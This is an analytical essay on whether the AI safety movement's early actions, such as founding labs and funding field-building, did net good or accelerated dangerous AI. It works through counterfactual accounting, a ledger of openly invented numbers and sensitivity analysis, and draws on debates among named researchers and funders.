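Comparing each action with what would have happened without it can mislead when several people in the same movement were about to do the same thing. Richard Ngo raises this problem in the second part of his 2026 series *What just happened?*, which is probably the most detailed case that alignment researchers sped up AI. He argues that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, the people most likely to release something similar were other researchers motivated by alignment, who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway.

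His best example is Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models until then, but in 2020 Irving and a colleague began work on Gopher, its first large one. Defenders who cite DeepMind's progress as evidence that OpenAI made little difference are therefore partly citing the safety movement's own work. (This doesn't apply to the large models that Nvidia and Microsoft built.)

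Suppose three safety-minded teams are each about to release a chatbot, and nobody else could release one for another year. If any one team dropped out, the other two would still release theirs at about the same time, so each team's own effect on the timing is close to zero. The three effects add up to roughly zero, but if all three teams dropped out, the first chatbot would come out a year later.

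Adding up separate effects can also overstate the total. If a company needed both an introduction and an investment to start a year early, each made 12 months' difference. The sum is 24 months, but the company started only 12 months early.

The net record is the difference between the real world and one in which nobody took early action, not the sum of people's separate effects. Responsibility can also be divided by splitting the joint effect. In these symmetrical examples, that gives four months to each team, and six months each to the introduction and the investment. The same applies to benefits, so if Britain's AI Safety Institute needed both a willing prime minister and experts from the safety movement, neither deserves all the credit.

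### An argument about what to include

In March 2026, Asya Bergal argued in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks had been extremely valuable. She makes grants for this work at Coefficient Giving, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A commenter replied that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of the same kind of work. If those count, the commenter wrote, capacity-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date", though it wasn't clear that they should.

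Oliver Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few sources people turn to when working out what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

Bergal agreed, and added that a world without the movement would probably be worse off. AI might arrive somewhat later in that world, but people would face its risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare".

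The commenter is right that a broad count should include the companies. But even if the companies resulted from the work, concluding that it was strongly net negative also requires showing that the movement made AI arrive much sooner, and the evidence on the race doesn't settle whether it did.

Bergal's claim that people would have had less time to prepare without the movement could be true even if dangerous AI would have arrived later, if people notice the danger only when they see a product like ChatGPT. Suppose that with the movement, people notice in 2023 and dangerous AI arrives in 2030, which gives them seven years. Suppose that without it, they notice two years later but the AI arrives only six months later, which gives them five and a half years. But if the race brought dangerous AI forward by more than it brought forward the warning, the movement left people with less time to prepare.

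We also risk counting benefits twice. Habryka's list consists mostly of reputation and influence, which lower the danger only when somebody acts on them. If we credit the movement with its influence on governments, we can't also credit it with the full value of the institutes that this influence helped to create. A broad count also has to include every large harm. Bergal includes the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried among the negatives and still guesses that the total is very positive, but she calls this an intuition and doesn't show the calculation.

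### An illustrative ledger

The numbers in this ledger are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the answer depends on them. Let B be the risk of catastrophe that early action removed, in percentage points. Let m be the number of months by which early action brought dangerous AI forward, and c the risk that each of those months added. Then

net = B − m·c

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12%, and ten more years of preparation would halve it. That is 6 percentage points over 120 months, so c is 0.05 points per month. If B is 0.5 points, the net is zero when m is 0.5 / 0.05, or ten months. Early action backfired if it accelerated AI by more than that.

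The table shows what happens when people include different things.

| What the ledger includes | B | m | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and harms of funded programmes only | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.09 |
| Benefits of the programmes, harms of the whole movement | 0.1 | 6 | −0.20 |
| Benefits of the whole movement, harms of the programmes | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.49 |
| Benefits and harms of the whole movement, 6 months' acceleration | 0.5 | 6 | +0.20 |
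| Benefits and harms of the whole movement, 14 months' acceleration | 0.5 | 14 | −0.20 |

Two of these ledgers apply different rules to each side, counting one broadly and the other narrowly. A critic who blames the movement for OpenAI but credits it only with some training courses will almost automatically get a negative total. A defender who credits it with every safety institute but counts only the few MATS alumni who work on capabilities will get a positive one. The subtitle of Landau-Taylor's essay goes further than either with the claim that activists "have only accelerated AI development", which amounts to setting B at zero.

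The narrow ledger and the broad one with 14 months' acceleration both follow the rules, but they have opposite signs because they address different questions. A donor deciding whether to fund another training programme needs the narrow ledger, while someone asking whether the world is safer because the movement existed needs the broad one.

### Which number matters most

Suppose our best guess for m is four months. The net is then 0.5 − 4 × 0.05, or +0.3. We can then change one number at a time.

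| Number changed | Range | Net at the low end | Net at the high end | Net is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, risk removed | 0.1 to 1 | −0.10 | +0.80 | 0.2 |
| c, added risk per month | 0.01 to 0.1 | +0.46 | +0.10 | 0.125 |
| m, months of acceleration | 0.5 to 24 | +0.48 | −0.70 | 10 |

The months of acceleration, m, make the most difference because people disagree about them by the largest factor. Doubling m has the same effect as doubling c, and it can move the total past zero just as easily as halving B. But the ranges for B and c each cover a factor of 10, while the range for m covers a factor of 48. The low end for m is two weeks, which is close to the lowest guesses about ChatGPT's effect on AGI, and the high end is two years, which allows for a race that keeps compounding. If B could be anywhere from 0.01 to 5, a factor of 500, then B would matter most.

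We can also vary all three numbers at once. Suppose they are independent and log-normal (so each is as likely to be twice its middle value as half of it), and each has a 90% chance of being inside its range. The net then has about a 75% chance of being positive, and m accounts for 59% of the uncertainty about its sign, measured as the variance of log(B / (m·c)).

However, the average net effect is only +0.12, because a small chance of a very long acceleration lowers it. If we extend the range for m to five years, the probability that early action did good falls only to 63%, but the average becomes −0.23. So Schmied's "maybe 60%" chance that the field has been net positive is compatible with a harmful average effect.

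People also disagree about c. One commenter on *What just happened?*, the opening post of Ngo's series, thought an earlier start had taken away time for slow, deep thinking that researchers can't make up later, which implies a high c. Others think alignment research done before large language models was mostly irrelevant to those models, which implies a low c. If the extra months would have achieved nothing, c is zero and no amount of acceleration could make the total negative.

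### Is faster AI only a cost?

So far the ledger treats every month of acceleration as pure harm. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that, arguing that faster AI would bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. If a month's earlier arrival has benefits worth a percentage points of risk, the ledger becomes

net = B − m·(c − a)

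About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.06% of the world's population each month. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that advanced AI, if all went well, would prevent every other death as soon as it arrived. Then *a* would be about 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 we assumed for *c*, and speeding up AI would be good on balance. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, *a* would be 0.006 and the net would reach zero at about 11 months instead of 10.

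This counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent will give c far more weight, and a month's delay in new medicines will hardly matter. According to the essay, though, almost nobody demands such long-range reasoning outside debates about AI.

None of this affects whether early action backfired, which depends only on the risk. But the net record is supposed to include all benefits and harms, so two people who agree on B, m and c could still disagree about it.

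### Models of field-building

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has commissioned some of the most explicit models of what field-building achieves. The models measure benefits in *quality-adjusted research years*, each roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on making AI models harder to fool. They multiply the time people spend on research by weights for their role, their ability and the relevance of their topic. They then subtract the research those people would have done without the programme. A professor counts as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. Some topics count 10 or 100 times as much as the standard one.

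| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
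| Atlas Fellowship for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

According to these figures, the social event did about 170 times as much good per dollar as hiring an excellent scientist. It cost only about $15 per person, many of the guests were professors, and the model assumes that each of them would shift their research very slightly towards safety. Without that shift, the estimated benefit would be zero.

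*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of its assumptions were second-hand and made after "a short moment of thought", and that the modellers then adjusted them to fit together. The Atlas Fellowship comes out worst, but the modellers hadn't discussed its numbers with its main organisers.

Some assumptions change the results enormously. The models discount research by 20% a year, so one research year now is worth six done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a research year now would be worth only 0.23 of one done eight years from now. Students do most of their research later, so this assumption largely determines whether it is better to spend money on them or on professionals.

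One of Arb Research's assessors of AI Safety Camp tried converting its results into the same unit. At $30,000 per new researcher and ten years of work from each, $1 million would buy 333 research years. This fell to about 75 after he applied the 20% discount and assumed that only half the recruits would become scientists. He added that a three-year wait before they entered the field would halve the figure again.

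We couldn't use these models to fill in B even if all their assumptions were right. The modellers chose research years as their unit because converting them into reduced risk would require much stronger assumptions. The models give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so they leave out everything that happened in California or at Bletchley. The published examples also give research with little relevance to safety a weight of zero, so someone who went from a programme into making AI more capable would count as a wasted place, with no harm to subtract.

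### What a good retrospective needs

Researchers have measured the results of some earlier philanthropic campaigns much more convincingly. In 2021 the economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender studied the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops that the Rockefeller and Ford foundations had helped to pay for. Because the new varieties suited some countries much better than others, and breeders released them at different times for different crops, the economists could compare countries that benefited early with similar ones that had to wait. Across 84 countries, they estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in the use of these varieties raised income per person by about 15%.

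Researchers could study some AI safety training programmes this way, but not the founding of OpenAI. McLean's interviews are probably the closest thing to a retrospective of the whole movement, but they contain opinions rather than measurements.

A reduction in risk of the size discussed here would be almost impossible to observe, even with many histories to compare. Suppose early action reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%. A researcher would need about 55,000 histories with the movement and another 55,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If AI turns out well, that will be almost no evidence that the movement helped, because a good outcome would have a probability of 90.5% with the movement and 90% without it.

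Every tally therefore has to use proxies, which are measurable things we hope are connected to risk, such as the number of researchers, the number of flaws that testers find, and models' scores on alignment tests. A proxy can improve while the danger grows. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs are drawn from intuition. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does three times as much damage per incident, the expected damage rises by 50% even though its alignment score has improved.

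The measures of harm are also proxies. Investment, publications and product release dates only indirectly indicate how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive. A critic who assumes that ChatGPT's early release brought AGI forward by the same amount makes the same kind of leap as a defender who treats each new researcher as a reduction in risk.

### Is such an uncertain tally worth making?

Early action removed about 1 percentage point of risk if we use the most favourable numbers in the ranges above, and added 2.3 points if we use the least favourable. A reader could reasonably object that a method which allows both answers is useless.

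This calculation shows what people have to believe to hold their opinions of the movement, though it is useless for grading the movement itself. If c is 0.05 and the whole movement sped up AI by only two weeks, the top of Christiano's guess for ChatGPT, early action had to remove only a little more than about 0.025 percentage points of risk to come out ahead. If the movement sped up AI by two years, the threshold rises to 1.2 points, nearly 50 times as much. Critics and defenders would learn more by arguing about the size of the speedup than by trading more examples of good and bad projects.

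Many decisions don't depend on the net record. Closing a fellowship now wouldn't undo the founding of DeepMind, and Bergal expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than past work did, because so many other people are now interested in AI. This is plausible, although one critic in another discussion thought that people who think independently about advanced AI still have an unusually large effect, because they work out what to build next.

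Habryka's most useful suggestion was to judge different kinds of capacity-building separately. He thinks some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. Roughly, the bad kind sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and the good kind puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. If the good kind removed 0.8 points of risk and the bad kind added 0.6, the net effect would be a 0.2-point reduction in risk, but a funder who looked only at that total would miss the chance to stop funding the harmful kind.

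Ngo distrusts attempts to calculate a net record. In *What just happened?* he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't do calculations on that scale reliably. He also thinks counterfactuals make it easy for people to deceive themselves, since history could always have gone many ways and people under pressure can choose the one that makes their work look best. He would rather ask whether people achieved the opposite of what they said they wanted, and withhold power from those who did and from communities that don't hold them accountable.

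He is right about the temptation, and it is a good reason to set the rules before anyone knows which side they will favour. But his own test also needs a counterfactual. He says the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities and mostly did the reverse. A commenter on his opening post asked what the balance would have been if nobody had publicly worked on alignment. Another suspected that capabilities were much easier to advance, in which case perhaps no available strategy would have produced a much better balance. Without some answer to these questions, we can't tell whether the community made the balance worse or just failed to stop it from getting worse.

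One of Ngo's proposals avoids most of this difficulty. He wants people who make complicated decisions to say which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when events prove those beliefs wrong. Open Philanthropy did the first part in 2017, when it explained what it hoped to gain from a seat on OpenAI's board. Anyone can compare that hope with what the board was able to do in November 2023, without estimating how many months sooner AGI will arrive because of the grant.
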